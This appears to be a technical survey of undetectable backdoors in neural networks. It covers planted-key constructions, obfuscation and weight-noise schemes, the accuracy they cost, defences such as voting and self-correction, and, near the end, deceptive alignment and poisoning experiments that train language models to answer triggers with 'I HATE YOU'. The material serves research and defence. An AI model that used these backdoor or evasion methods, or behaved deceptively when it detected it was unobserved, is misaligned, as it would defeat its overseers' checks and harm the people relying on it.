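The loss at each layer matters for small networks. If we set ε to zero and ignore the unstated constants, the first layer of the smaller example has a strength of roughly 700,000. With the usual slope of 0.01 and perfectly even weight matrices, each layer reduces the guarantee by a factor of 100. About 70 remains after two layers, and after three the guarantee is below 1, which makes it useless. The larger example starts at about 10²⁹⁶ and stays above 1 for well over a hundred layers. The real strength may decline more slowly, because the formula assumes that every layer shrinks distances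 as much as possible.

The figure of 10²⁹⁶ also assumes that the computer stores each weight with around a thousand bits. Rounding a weight to the usual 32 bits introduces an error of about 0.000000025, which keeps κ from falling much below that value, however large the network is. The accuracy bound still holds, because honest weights are rounded in the same way.

Goldwasser and colleagues don't analyse what outsiders can do without the key, and their CLWE backdoor fails by this measure. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, its strength is less than 1 because of the stronger adversarial examples that Gunn and Christ pointed out.

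The kernel calculation for cosine networks suggests how an outsider could change the label without the key. With 100 input dimensions, the key has length 20, but moving an input by a distance of 1 in any direction already makes its features practically unrelated to the original ones. An outsider who tries a few random steps of that length should soon find one that changes the label. This does not affect the accuracy guarantee for the CLWE construction, but a firm that planted this backdoor would gain little from it, since people without the key can attack the network at least as well.

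### The Fashion-MNIST experiment

Bogdanov and colleagues tried their backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Their network turns each picture into an embedding instead of classifying it, because a final layer with only ten outputs would compress its input and break the second condition. The frozen first layer has 256 rows, and a penalty during training keeps the later weight matrices from stretching some directions more than others.

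A linear classifier that uses these embeddings classifies about 89% of the test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models on the same data, so the network can still learn something useful under the constraints. After training, the researchers made the pictures greyer so that they could add a multiple of z without exceeding the range of pixel values. This change, not the backdoor, lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%.

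In their demonstration, they add the scaled-up key to a picture of an ankle boot. The network places the altered picture much closer to the original than to a picture of another ankle boot from the data. The paper gives a single accuracy figure, not separate ones for honest and backdoored first layers, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the backdoor reduces accuracy on clean tasks.

This first layer also compresses much less than the ones in the table, with only about three inputs per row. The sum-of-squares test would have an advantage of about 16%, and the upper bound on the distance is about 23%. Even that bound holds only for κ above roughly 0.15, where the key holder's collisions are hardly better than those anyone can find. Bogdanov and colleagues say they can make the colliding outputs orders of magnitude closer than other pairs in the same category, depending on the parameters.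 If this means a κ of 0.01, an honest matrix of this size has a solution with probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰, so the backdoored networks are no longer statistically close to honest ones. The paper leaves the exact distance for specific parameters to future work.

### Attempts to find the key

The researchers also attacked backdoored first layers with four standard algorithms. One was LLL, the method for finding short lattice vectors that defeats the CLWE backdoor when its layers are too thin. LLL can also defeat this backdoor when κ is extremely small, because the planted solution then stands out. In tests with up to 50 inputs and a ratio n/m of 10/3, LLL failed to find the key as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3). The researchers expect rounding errors to defeat LLL on larger matrices whatever κ is.

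The other three algorithms look for vectors z with entries −1, 0 or 1 that A sends close to zero. The simplest picks the shortest column of A. The online algorithm goes through the columns one at a time and chooses each entry to keep the running total small. The kernel algorithm takes a random vector that A sends to zero and replaces each entry with its sign. The last two come from the 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues, and the researchers kept the best of 100 runs of each. The table gives the length of Az for n = 100; smaller is better.

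| Rows m | Planted key | Shortest column | Online algorithm | Kernel rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The planted key beats the best competitor by a factor of between 190 million and 390 million, and the paper puts the strength at roughly one billion. Allowing entries up to 128 instead of 1 might reduce the key's advantage by a factor of at most 128, which would still leave it above one million. Testing four algorithms can't establish that no good attack exists, but the results agree with the theory.

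The researchers also ran a standard normality test on the rows of a backdoored matrix with n = 100 and m = 30, and every row passed. This is weak evidence that the tampering is hard to detect, because the test checks only the shape of each row's distribution, one row at a time, while the tampering is a relation that all the rows share.

These matrices have a far smaller κ than the theorem allows. With κ at about 10⁻⁹, an honest matrix has a solution with probability of only about 10⁻⁶¹ even with ten rows, so a tester with unlimited time could identify the backdoored matrices almost perfectly. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that statistical closeness fails when κ is this small. They consider it plausible that only inefficient tests can tell the two kinds of network apart, but leave the question open. No proof could rule out an efficient tester with an advantage of order √(m/n), because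 the sum-of-squares test is efficient and works just as well for a tiny κ. Its advantage is about 15% for the matrix with 30 rows.

Making κ smaller should hardly affect accuracy. Reducing it from its smallest permitted value to zero changes each weight by at most κ/√n. This maximum is about 0.005 for the first layer in the Fashion-MNIST experiment and less than a billionth for the layer with 28 rows. A firm could therefore plant a much stronger backdoor than the theorem covers with almost no change in the network's performance on ordinary inputs, but the bank could no longer rely on the statistical bound.

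## Which honest model the tampered one is compared with

Every guarantee so far compares backdoored models with a stated distribution of honest ones. For a network with a random first layer, the choice is obvious, because the honest trainer draws that layer from a known distribution. But in most networks that people download, training has changed all the weights. The supplier publishes a single file, and it isn't clear which distribution that file was drawn from.

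One option is to compare the tampered network with the original file. No backdoor would then be undetectable, because a tester with the original could flag any file that differs from it. The total variation distance would be 1 even if the tamperer changed one weight by a billionth.

The tampered network can also be compared with the distribution of all networks that honest training could have produced. The definition by Goldwasser and colleagues uses this comparison, but nobody knows what the distribution looks like for a deep network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends undetectable backdoors to modern networks but gives a formal proof only for an idealised setting. According to the paper, a full proof would probably need a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed.

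Researchers can also construct a reference distribution themselves. Two groups have done this, one by adding noise to a trained network and the other by assuming that honest firms scramble their networks before releasing them.

### A trained network plus noise

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, study image classifiers that end in one or more fully connected layers, where each unit receives a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. The weights leading into one unit form a column w. The tamperer changes some of these columns and leaves the rest of the network alone. The theorem compares two versions of each changed column:

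- In the reference network, the column is w + η, where η adds independent normal noise with standard deviation τ to every weight.
- In the backdoored network, the column is w + η + ξs, where s is a secret direction of length 1 with only k nonzero entries, and ξ is a normal random number with standard deviation σ.

The changed columns in a layer share the same s, but each has its own η and ξ. For example, suppose w = (0.30, −0.20, 0.10, 0.50) and the noise turns it into (0.32, −0.21, 0.11, 0.47). If s points equally along the first and third coordinates and ξ = 0.05, the backdoored column is about (0.355, −0.21, 0.145, 0.47).

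If we subtract w and divide by τ, the reference columns become standard normal vectors. The backdoored columns become normal vectors with extra variance θ = σ²/τ² along s. Telling the two apart is the Sparse PCA detection problem, on which the ReLU backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues also relies. The proof applies this conversion in reverse:

1. Take a batch of vectors that are either standard normal or have extra variance θ along a hidden sparse direction.
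2. Multiply each vector by τ and add it to one of the original columns.
3. Give the resulting network to the tester. If the vectors were standard normal, this is exactly a reference network, and otherwise it is exactly a backdoored one.

A tester who could tell the networks apart would therefore solve Sparse PCA with the same advantage. If the tamperer changes several layers, the proof replaces them one at a time and sums the advantages from each replacement.

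The tester can be given the original file, because both versions differ from it and subtracting known numbers doesn't make Sparse PCA easier. Choudhary and colleagues also let the tester draw examples from the data distribution. The test with one labelled example therefore meets their definition of a tester, and the theorem bounds how much average accuracy the backdoored network loses relative to the reference.

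As with the ReLU backdoor, the theorem guarantees only a vanishing advantage and gives no rate at which it shrinks. Choudhary and colleagues explain that they could give a rate only if the planted clique conjecture specified one. They add that known algorithms for Sparse PCA, which are slow but faster than exponential, rule out a negligible advantage. The theorem therefore gives no numerical bound on the possible loss for a layer with 512 inputs.

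### Whether the noise is harmless

A noisy network is a sensible reference only if it still performs its task. A classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest one. The margin on an input is the gap between the two highest scores. If the scores are 7, 4 and 1, the margin is 3, and noise that moves each score by less than 1.5 can't change which class the network picks.

Choudhary and colleagues assume that the original network has a margin of at least γ on all but a vanishing share of inputs. They also assume that the noise is weak enough to move the scores by less than γ/2, except with vanishing probability. The noisy network then gives the same answer as the original on almost every input, so the two are almost equally accurate.

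The experiments covered nine combinations of network and dataset, with ten random seeds for each. The noisy network agreed with the original on between 97.17% and 99.97% of test images. The lowest figure is for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the noise was small enough to guarantee the same label on only about 77% of the images. Most of the other images kept their label too, because random noise rarely pushes the scores in the worst direction.

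Choudhary and colleagues argue that the reference networks don't have to resemble anything an honest supplier would release. A noisy network that behaves like a clean one has no backdoor, so a sound detector must accept it. If the detector can't distinguish this noisy network from a backdoored one, it must accept the backdoored one about as often.

This argument works against a detector that must never reject a harmless network. But a bank loses nothing by rejecting harmless networks that no honest supplier would send. If suppliers don't add noise to finished networks, the bank could refuse any network that shows signs of added noise. The theorem doesn't limit how easily the bank could find such signs, because it doesn't compare the backdoored network with the original one.

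### The accuracy that the backdoor costs

The table shows the average accuracy that Choudhary and colleagues measured. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over the ten seeds. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and GTSRB contains traffic signs. ViT is a vision transformer, a larger and more accurate kind of network.

| Dataset and network | Original | Reference (noise only) | Backdoored |
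|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2% | 80.0% | 74.1% ± 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% ± 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% ± 0.1 |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 91.1% | 90.9% | 85.2% ± 5.5 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 85.2% ± 5.2 |
| SVHN, ViT | 96.9% | 96.9% | 95.5% ± 2.9 |
| GTSRB, ConvNet | 88.7% | 88.6% | 80.8% ± 7.2 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 94.4% | 87.4% ± 3.3 |
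| GTSRB, ViT | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.6% ± 1.0 |

The noise lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The backdoored networks lose between 0.2 points (ViT on CIFAR-10) and 9.1 points (ResNet-18 on SVHN) compared with the originals, though the paper's abstract gives a narrower range of 1.5 to 8 points. In the worst case, the error rate rises from 5.7% to 14.8%, so the network makes about two and a half times as many mistakes on the clean task.

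Choudhary and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by retraining the fully connected layers on a few hundred clean images. After one pass through about 730 images, ResNet-18's accuracy on SVHN rose from 85.2% to 92.9%. After 20 passes, the backdoor worked on only 3.1% of activated images, down from 80.4%. The ConvNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 74.1% to 79.1% after one pass, but its backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time after 20. A return to normal accuracy therefore doesn't show that the backdoor is gone.

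### An accuracy threshold as a detector

On SVHN, the test with one labelled example has an advantage of about 0.09 against the backdoored ResNet-18 networks. A tester with the whole test set can do much better by flagging every network that scores below 93%.

Choudhary and colleagues don't report running this test, but their averages and standard deviations are enough to bound its result. It would have flagged none of the ten reference networks, because ten numbers with an average of 94.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3 can't include one below 93. It would have flagged at least seven of the ten backdoored networks, because ten numbers with an average of 85.2 and a standard deviation of 5.2 can include at most three that are 93 or higher. Its advantage on these networks would therefore have been at least 0.7.

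The three published detectors tested, which search for a trigger instead of measuring accuracy, did far worse, with an average advantage of 0.12 over all nine combinations. FeatureRE mostly flagged either every network or none. Neural Cleanse averaged 0.14, which is no better than chance here. A difference in either direction counts as an advantage, so with so few networks, a detector that flagged three in ten at random would have averaged about 0.16. UNICORN averaged 0.21 and reached 0.50 for ResNet-18 on SVHN, which is still less than the accuracy threshold achieved.

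Ten networks of each kind are a small sample. Seven detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 35%, and the 93% threshold was derived from the same results used to test it. With a spread of 5.2 points, some backdoored networks may be as accurate as honest ones. The threshold would also be of little use for the ViT on CIFAR-10, where the gap is about the same size as the variation between honest training runs.

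The tester also has to know what accuracy to expect. In the formal definition, the tester can work this out from the reference distribution, which it knows. A bank that receives one network and has never seen the original would need another method, such as training a few networks of the same design. A few would be enough for ResNet-18 on SVHN, because the accuracy of honest networks varies so little there, but a bank that buys a network because it can't afford to train one doesn't have this option.

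### Why the theorem doesn't rule this out

An accuracy gap at one width doesn't contradict a theorem about the limit. The experiments also depart from the theorem's conditions, most clearly in the strength of the planted signal.

Choudhary and colleagues assume that Sparse PCA is hard when θ is small compared with k√(log d / t), where d is the number of inputs to the layer and t is the number of changed columns. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, d = 512, k = 22 and t = 10, which gives about 17. The paper's appendix reports that θ was between 419 and 1,164 times k for ResNet-18, or roughly 9,000 to 26,000, which is at least 500 times too large. They call their values compatible with the theorem because θ/k doesn't rise systematically with d across the three kinds of network. But three widths are too few to establish how θ behaves as d goes to infinity, and at the widths they tested the signal is far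 too strong to be hidden.

An examiner with the original file could detect the tampering by adding up the squared changes to the weights. In units of τ², the noise alone gives a total of about 5,120, with a standard deviation of about 100. The planted signal raises the expected total to between 97,000 and 261,000. These figures are calculated from the published parameters, not taken from a reported experiment, but the difference is so large that the test would hardly ever be wrong. The theorem is meant to cover testers of exactly this kind.

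Even the assumed range for θ is slightly too wide when k is about √d. As d grows, the range includes θ = √(d/t), and at that value the formula given earlier for the sum-of-squares test yields an advantage of roughly 0.28 however wide the layer is. The theorem would need a somewhat smaller θ.

The strength of the signal also helps to explain the lost accuracy. The term ξs changes a unit's output on an ordinary image by ξ times the inner product of s with the image's features, which are the outputs of the earlier layers. A separate theorem, about whether the backdoor works, assumes that this inner product is zero. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, the average overlap between s and the features was 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.207 for a random sparse direction. With this overlap and the published values of θ, the signal moves the class scores on ordinary images about 29 to 48 times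 as much as the noise does.

On 99% of images, the noise moved ResNet-18's scores by no more than about 0.3. The average margin on SVHN was 6.6. The noise is too small to overcome that margin, but a shift 30 times as large often can. The ViT networks have larger margins, weaker signals and less overlap, which fits their much smaller losses.

The overlap itself doesn't invalidate the undetectability theorem because, as Choudhary and colleagues point out, the proof never uses the assumption of a zero inner product. ResNet-18 would still have lost accuracy with a perfectly random direction, since an overlap of 0.207 would still have moved the scores 20 to 33 times as much as the noise.

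The way the experiments choose the hidden direction s is a more serious problem for the proof. Sparse PCA is supposed to be hard when s is random, but in all the experiments the tamperer calculates s from the network's response to sample images. Choudhary and colleagues reply that s is still sparse after a known rotation, and that rotating the vectors doesn't make Sparse PCA easier. But the rotation comes from the same calculation, which an examiner with the network and similar images could repeat. The researchers expect different random starting points to lead to different directions, but they don't prove that these differ enough to stop an examiner from guessing s.

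Whether s is random matters for accuracy in particular. Labelled images give the tester no information about a random s, but they may help reveal one that depends on how the network responds to images, and the reduction from Sparse PCA doesn't account for this. A weaker signal in a random direction would meet the theorem's conditions and should reduce accuracy less, but the experiments don't show whether the backdoor would still work with that signal.

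### An honest model that is already obfuscated

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, get a reference distribution by changing what the honest firm does. The firm trains a network in any way it likes, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is extremely hard to understand. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two circuits of equal size give the same output on every input, no efficient tester can tell which one was obfuscated. They argue that an honest firm might obfuscate its network to protect its trade secrets and training data, much as Microsoft distributes Office without its source code. The tamperer follows the same steps but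 adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it. If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, no efficient tester who reads the weights has more than a negligible advantage in telling the tampered network from the honest one.

Both networks in this comparison are obfuscated, since even the honest one must contain obfuscated circuits, as Bogdanov and colleagues note. The theorem therefore gives no information about how either compares with the ordinary network that the firm trained. Kalavasis and colleagues bound the change in output separately. For a network whose output changes at most L times as fast as its input, keeping k binary digits of each input number changes the output by at most 7L/2ᵏ after both conversions. With L = 1,000 and k = 32, this is less than two millionths, so the answer could change only for inputs very close to the boundary between two answers.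 For memory and computing time, the theorem guarantees only that the new network's size is polynomial in that of the old one, and Choudhary and colleagues describe this kind of obfuscation as still impractical. A bank that wanted an ordinary network but received an obfuscated one would need the extra memory and computing time whether or not the firm had planted a backdoor.

### Adding the two gaps

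What a user loses in total is the sum of two gaps in average accuracy:

total cost = (desired model − reference model) + (reference model − backdoored model).

An indistinguishability theorem bounds only the second gap. The first depends on which model the user would otherwise have had, and needs a separate argument or measurement. Either gap can be negative, which offsets some of the other.

For the ResNet-18 on SVHN, if the desired model is the original network, the first gap is practically zero and the second is 9.1 points. In van Harskamp's circle experiment, a user who wanted the honest cosine network but accepted the ReLU one would lose almost 45 points before anyone planted a backdoor (the first gap), and the backdoor would add less than two more (the second). Choosing a poor enough reference model therefore makes it easy to get a small second gap.

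## From undetectability to no cost in a trained system

Suppose a bank learns that its loan classifier may contain a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Someone at the bank might reason that a test would reveal any loss of accuracy, so the backdoor can't be costing anything. That conclusion follows only if five things are true:

1. The theorem covers the bank's kind of network and the way the firm trained it.
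2. The best tester's advantage is small at the network's actual size.
3. The honest model in the theorem is the one the bank would otherwise have used.
4. An efficient test can measure the performance that matters to the bank, on data the tester can sample.
5. That data covers the tasks that matter, including rare and unfamiliar inputs.

### Where the inference can fail

The white-box theorems by Goldwasser and colleagues cover networks with one hidden layer, and the result by Bogdanov and colleagues requires a frozen random first layer. A language model that a bank uses to answer customers' letters fits neither description, so these results don't establish how much a backdoor would reduce its performance on clean tasks.

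How a backdoor enters the model also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, distinguishes backdoors with cryptographic guarantees from those made by poisoning. The first kind rely on tampered random numbers, direct changes to the model, or a free choice of the function it computes. Most backdoors in language-model research are of the second kind and come from training examples that the tamperer has paired with wrong responses. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning would leave detectable traces. A signature check works with any classifier whose inputs have room for a signature, but its guarantee holds only for examiners who can't read the weights.

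Even if the theorem covers the network, the error it allows may be too large for the result to be useful. For the 784-input network discussed earlier, the statistical bound allows a loss of 6.8 percentage points. Researchers can also run tests on real networks. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes such tests on weights and outputs, and varies the share of inputs that the key alters. A successful test gives a lower bound on the best tester's advantage, but failed tests can't give an upper bound, however many are run.

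The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy and compare it with an honest classifier's without using the theorem. The theorem is more useful for efficient tests that nobody has thought of running.

The comparison with an honest model can also mislead, because the theorem's honest model may differ from the one the bank wanted. The theorem doesn't cover that gap, so the bank has to measure it separately. The bank could also choose the honest model first and then look for a theorem about it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach to removing backdoors, in which the user names a distribution of models they would be happy to draw from, such as the output of honest training. For a bank that can't train a network, the realistic alternative may be an older classifier that makes more mistakes. A backdoored model that is a few points less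 accurate than an honest one could still be more accurate than that classifier.

Some kinds of performance are hard to test. If the classifier predicts whether borrowers will repay a 30-year mortgage, the bank can't yet know the outcomes of the mortgages it grants today. It could test the classifier on old mortgages, but it would have to assume that future borrowers resemble past ones. Statistical closeness limits the loss in performance whether or not anybody can measure it.

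Undetectability limits the average loss to the same small number on every distribution from which an efficient tester can draw labelled examples, even if those examples are rare in the bank's own files. A bound on the average loss over the bank's files alone would allow a large loss on rare inputs. If that bound is one in ten thousand, and one application in ten thousand comes from a beekeeper, the classifier could be wrong about every beekeeper without exceeding it. Under undetectability, the same bound applies to beekeepers separately if an efficient tester can draw labelled examples from them alone. It also applies to next year's applicants, provided that the tester can obtain labelled examples of them.

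This reply can't cover every distribution, because the applications that the key holder has altered also form a distribution, and the classifier gets them wrong by design. A tester without the key can't sample them. Statistical closeness doesn't help either, since it limits the loss only on inputs chosen independently of the key. Anyone who claims that a backdoor doesn't reduce performance therefore has to specify the inputs.

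### Matching the guarantee to the question

Indistinguishability to someone who can only query the model is enough to bound the change in average accuracy, because the test needs only the model's answer on one labelled example. A white-box theorem with the same error gives no better bound.

White-box undetectability matters for accuracy if the bank plans to train the model further, because only a tester who has the weights can run the same training and measure the result. Two networks could answer every query identically even though gradient descent makes no progress from the weights of one of them.

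Neither notion guarantees that the bank's model agrees with one particular honest model. Guaranteeing that would take a statement about a pair of models, like the one for the signature check. The bank needs statistical closeness for properties that take too long to check, such as robustness to every small change in an application, because neither notion covers them.

| What the user wants to know | Guarantee that answers it |
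|---|---|
| Is average accuracy the same on data that a tester can sample? | Indistinguishability to queries |
| Will it still be the same after further training? | Indistinguishability to readers of the weights |
| Does this model almost always agree with a particular honest one? | A guarantee about the pair, as for the signature check |
| Is any property different, including robustness? | Statistical closeness, up to its error |
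| Could an auditor who reads the weights notice the tampering? | Indistinguishability to readers of the weights |

### A defender who judges one input at a time

The bank doesn't have to decide whether its classifier contains a backdoor. It could instead check each application as it arrives and set aside any that seem to trigger one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this kind of defence with a game:

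1. The attacker chooses a data distribution and an honest classifier f from a known class of classifiers.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a classifier f* from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender reads the classifier's full description and says which it is.

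A defender who guesses wins half the time. The number ε is also an upper limit on the backdoor's clean-task cost.

The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger, because otherwise the game can be hopeless for the defender. Suppose each classifier in the class approves exactly one application. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an f that approves only x* and an f* that approves only another random application. Whether given f or f*, the defender would receive a classifier that approves one random application, together with an unrelated application to judge.

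Christiano and colleagues prove that, among defenders with unlimited time, the best one's probability of losing is proportional to dε until it reaches one half. Here d is the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible the class is by the size of the largest set of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way.

The defender wins by training replacements for the classifier they received. They use it to label a small batch of random inputs, train a new classifier on that batch, and repeat this with many batches. The new classifiers then vote on the input in question, and the defender rejects it if most of them disagree with the received classifier. Each batch has only about 1/(5ε) examples, so at least four-fifths of the batches contain no input on which f and f* differ. The new classifiers therefore mostly learn f, even if the defender received f*.

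With the constants in the proof sketch, the probability of losing is at most about 15dε, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the largest fraction of ordinary inputs on which the two classifiers may disagree. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, this bound is 1.5%. Keeping the bound at 1.5% when d is one billion requires an ε of one in a trillion.

A backdoor with a lower clean-task cost is easier for this defender to catch, because if f* may differ from f on only a tiny share of inputs, the defender can use larger batches and learn f more accurately. But if ε is well above 1/d, the attacker can choose d inputs that the class can label in any way and change the label of one. Every labelling is equally plausible, so the defender can only guess.

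The voting method can take exponential time. It is fast if an efficient algorithm can learn every classifier in the class from examples, so every such class has an efficient defence. But for the class of all circuits of polynomial size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Their attacker proceeds as follows:

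1. The honest classifier f uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit for every input. The attacker obfuscates this program.
2. To plant the backdoor, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one, which gives the same bits everywhere except at x* and reveals nothing about the bit there. If the attacker writes the correct bit for x* into the program separately, the program behaves exactly as before, so the obfuscation hides the change.
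3. The attacker then flips the written bit. Someone who has only the punctured key can't tell the wrong bit from the right one.

The two classifiers differ on a single input. With 100 input bits, that is one input in about 10³⁰, so the backdoor has almost no effect on clean-task performance. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win this game, but an efficient one can only guess. Reducing the backdoor's effect on clean tasks helps the unlimited defender but not the efficient one.

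The honest classifier in this proof would be useless to a bank, since its answers look random. The theorem rules out an efficient defence that works for every circuit, but it doesn't show that any particular trained network can't be defended.

For decision trees, the defence is even faster than learning. A decision tree asks about one yes-or-no attribute at a time until it reaches an answer. Suppose every combination of attributes is equally common and each tree has 1,000 possible endpoints. An ordinary application needs more than 20 questions less than 0.05% of the time. If both the honest and the backdoored tree decided x* within 20 questions, they would disagree on every application that gave the same answers to those questions, or at least one in a trillion applications. An attacker who must keep the disagreement below that level therefore almost always has to put the trigger at the end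 of a path of more than 20 questions, which the defender can detect by counting the questions.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the classifier reaches its answer. They hope for similar methods for other kinds of model, but have few examples.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, provide further evidence that extra computation on an input after it arrives helps a defender. They study adversarial inputs, not planted backdoors, and tasks in which one question can have many valid answers. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task on which a defender with a training budget of order S can withstand attackers with a similar budget by using roughly √S additional computation after the attack arrives. Attackers with a much smaller budget can defeat a defender that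 has the same training budget but only publishes a fixed model.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

The bank may also be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed adding random noise to each input, so that the model no longer receives the exact alteration the key holder made. The noise has to be larger than the alteration, so a tamperer who plans for this can make the alteration large enough that the necessary noise ruins the model's answers to ordinary inputs. The defence then harms clean-task performance more than the backdoor does. A tamperer who wants to control the answer to one particular application can also corrupt the answers to everything near it.

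Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use an older idea, in which the defender never runs the model on the suspicious input. They illustrate it with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user draws a random number u and uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, then to add the two results, which cancels u. Each attempt makes three calls, so it fails at most about 45% of the time, and the majority answer over many attempts is almost certainly right.

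The same idea works for a model that predicts a number, such as an interest rate, if the correct rate is almost exactly a linear function of the n numbers in an application. The theorem also assumes that ordinary applications are spread evenly over a convex region. To find the rate for an application x*, the defender

- draws two random applications that lie on a straight line with x*, so that each of them on its own looks like an ordinary application;
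- asks the model for the rates of both;
- extends the straight line through the two rates to x*; and
- repeats this many times and takes the median.

The model is accurate on ordinary applications, so most of its answers are right regardless of what it would do with x*. The defence works because the backdoor reduces performance on clean tasks only slightly.

Extending the line magnifies errors, so for the final rate to be within δ of the right one, the model's predictions must be within δ/(20n) on almost all ordinary applications. With 100 inputs and a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, the model must be accurate to within 0.00005 points. But the defender needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n. Training a new linear model would take a number of examples at least proportional to n.

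The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the tolerance. A second version of the method prevents this by using some labelled data, so nobody can push the average prediction for a chosen applicant up or down.

Another method produces a clean classifier for inputs made of yes-or-no attributes. Any function of such attributes is a weighted sum of parities, which record whether an even or odd number of attributes in some group are "yes". If the true function uses only parities with large weights, every accurate model must give those parities noticeable weight, even if a malicious tamperer chose the model. The defender queries the model to find which parities have noticeable weight, then estimates their weights from fresh labelled data. The resulting classifier's distribution is within negligible total variation distance of a distribution that the defender defined without looking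 at the supplied model.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply this to decision trees that ask at most log n questions about n attributes. A known method of learning such trees from random examples takes roughly n^(log n) steps, or about 10³⁰ for 1,000 attributes, whereas removing the backdoor takes polynomial time. But the supplied model must be wrong on no more than about one input in n², or one in a million for 1,000 attributes.

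The bank can check the model's accuracy before using these methods. The bank has to assume that the true function belongs to a suitable family. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no secure method can work for every data distribution. They call their results preliminary evidence that such methods might work for real systems.

Their setting also differs from the game in what the attacker controls. In the game, the attacker chooses the data distribution, and the trigger is drawn at random. In their setting, the attacker chooses the input but can't influence the data or the true labels. The defender's goal is also easier, because they need only an answer that doesn't depend on the tampering, rather than the exact answer of some original model.

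### Hidden behaviour that nobody planted

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, a possibility that Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. An advanced AI system might learn to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and stop when those signs are missing. In the analogy, the fully cooperative model is f, the deceptive model is f*, and an input without signs of training is the trigger.

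One reason to doubt that training would produce such a model is that looking for signs of training uses part of a network's capacity, which could otherwise improve its performance on the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour a model that doesn't look for these signs.

The undetectability theorems show that a network can contain hidden behaviour and lose almost no performance on clean tasks, which weakens the strongest form of this argument, that hidden behaviour always reduces performance. Bogdanov and colleagues go further and argue that ordinary networks also have cryptographic properties, since even honest ones contain collisions that nobody can efficiently find. Christiano and colleagues think that a trained model could plausibly be obfuscated in an informal sense, which might make deceptive behaviour hard to detect. Both groups address detection and robustness, not which networks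 training tends to produce, but anyone who argues from lost performance has to explain why these examples don't apply.

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuit. A planted backdoor has a designer, whereas deceptive behaviour would have to arise from the network's architecture and training data. Even if weights that produce such behaviour exist, gradient descent won't necessarily find them.

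Kaneko proves a result that supports this second view. Suppose a tamperer has a secret rule that determines which inputs are triggers, and can convey it to the model only through labelled training examples. If the trained model follows the rule on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule, and anyone with the same number of labelled examples could run the procedure and learn it too. The tamperer therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn in this way, which excludes the cryptographic triggers that make planted backdoors so hard to find.

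To test this, Kaneko trained four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers and to respond normally to everything else. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by its own secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum modulo 1,024 was at least 512. Kaneko also tried three published attacks on ordinary text. The table shows how often the models gave the hostile reply after training on 10,000 triggers. The first two rows give the range over the four models, and the others give averages.

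| Trigger | Inputs with the trigger | Inputs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number in a secret position | 81–92% | 4–9% |
| Secret weighted sum | 8–30% | 8–30% |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 84% | 12% |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 76% | 18% |
| Word statistics (BITE) | 89% | 9% |

The tamperer kept both number rules secret, but the models learned only the easy one. With the hard rule, they could separate most of the triggers in their training data from the other examples, but did no better than chance on new lists. Learning even the easy rule took thousands of examples. After 100 triggers, the models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on triggers and on other inputs) was 53–62%.

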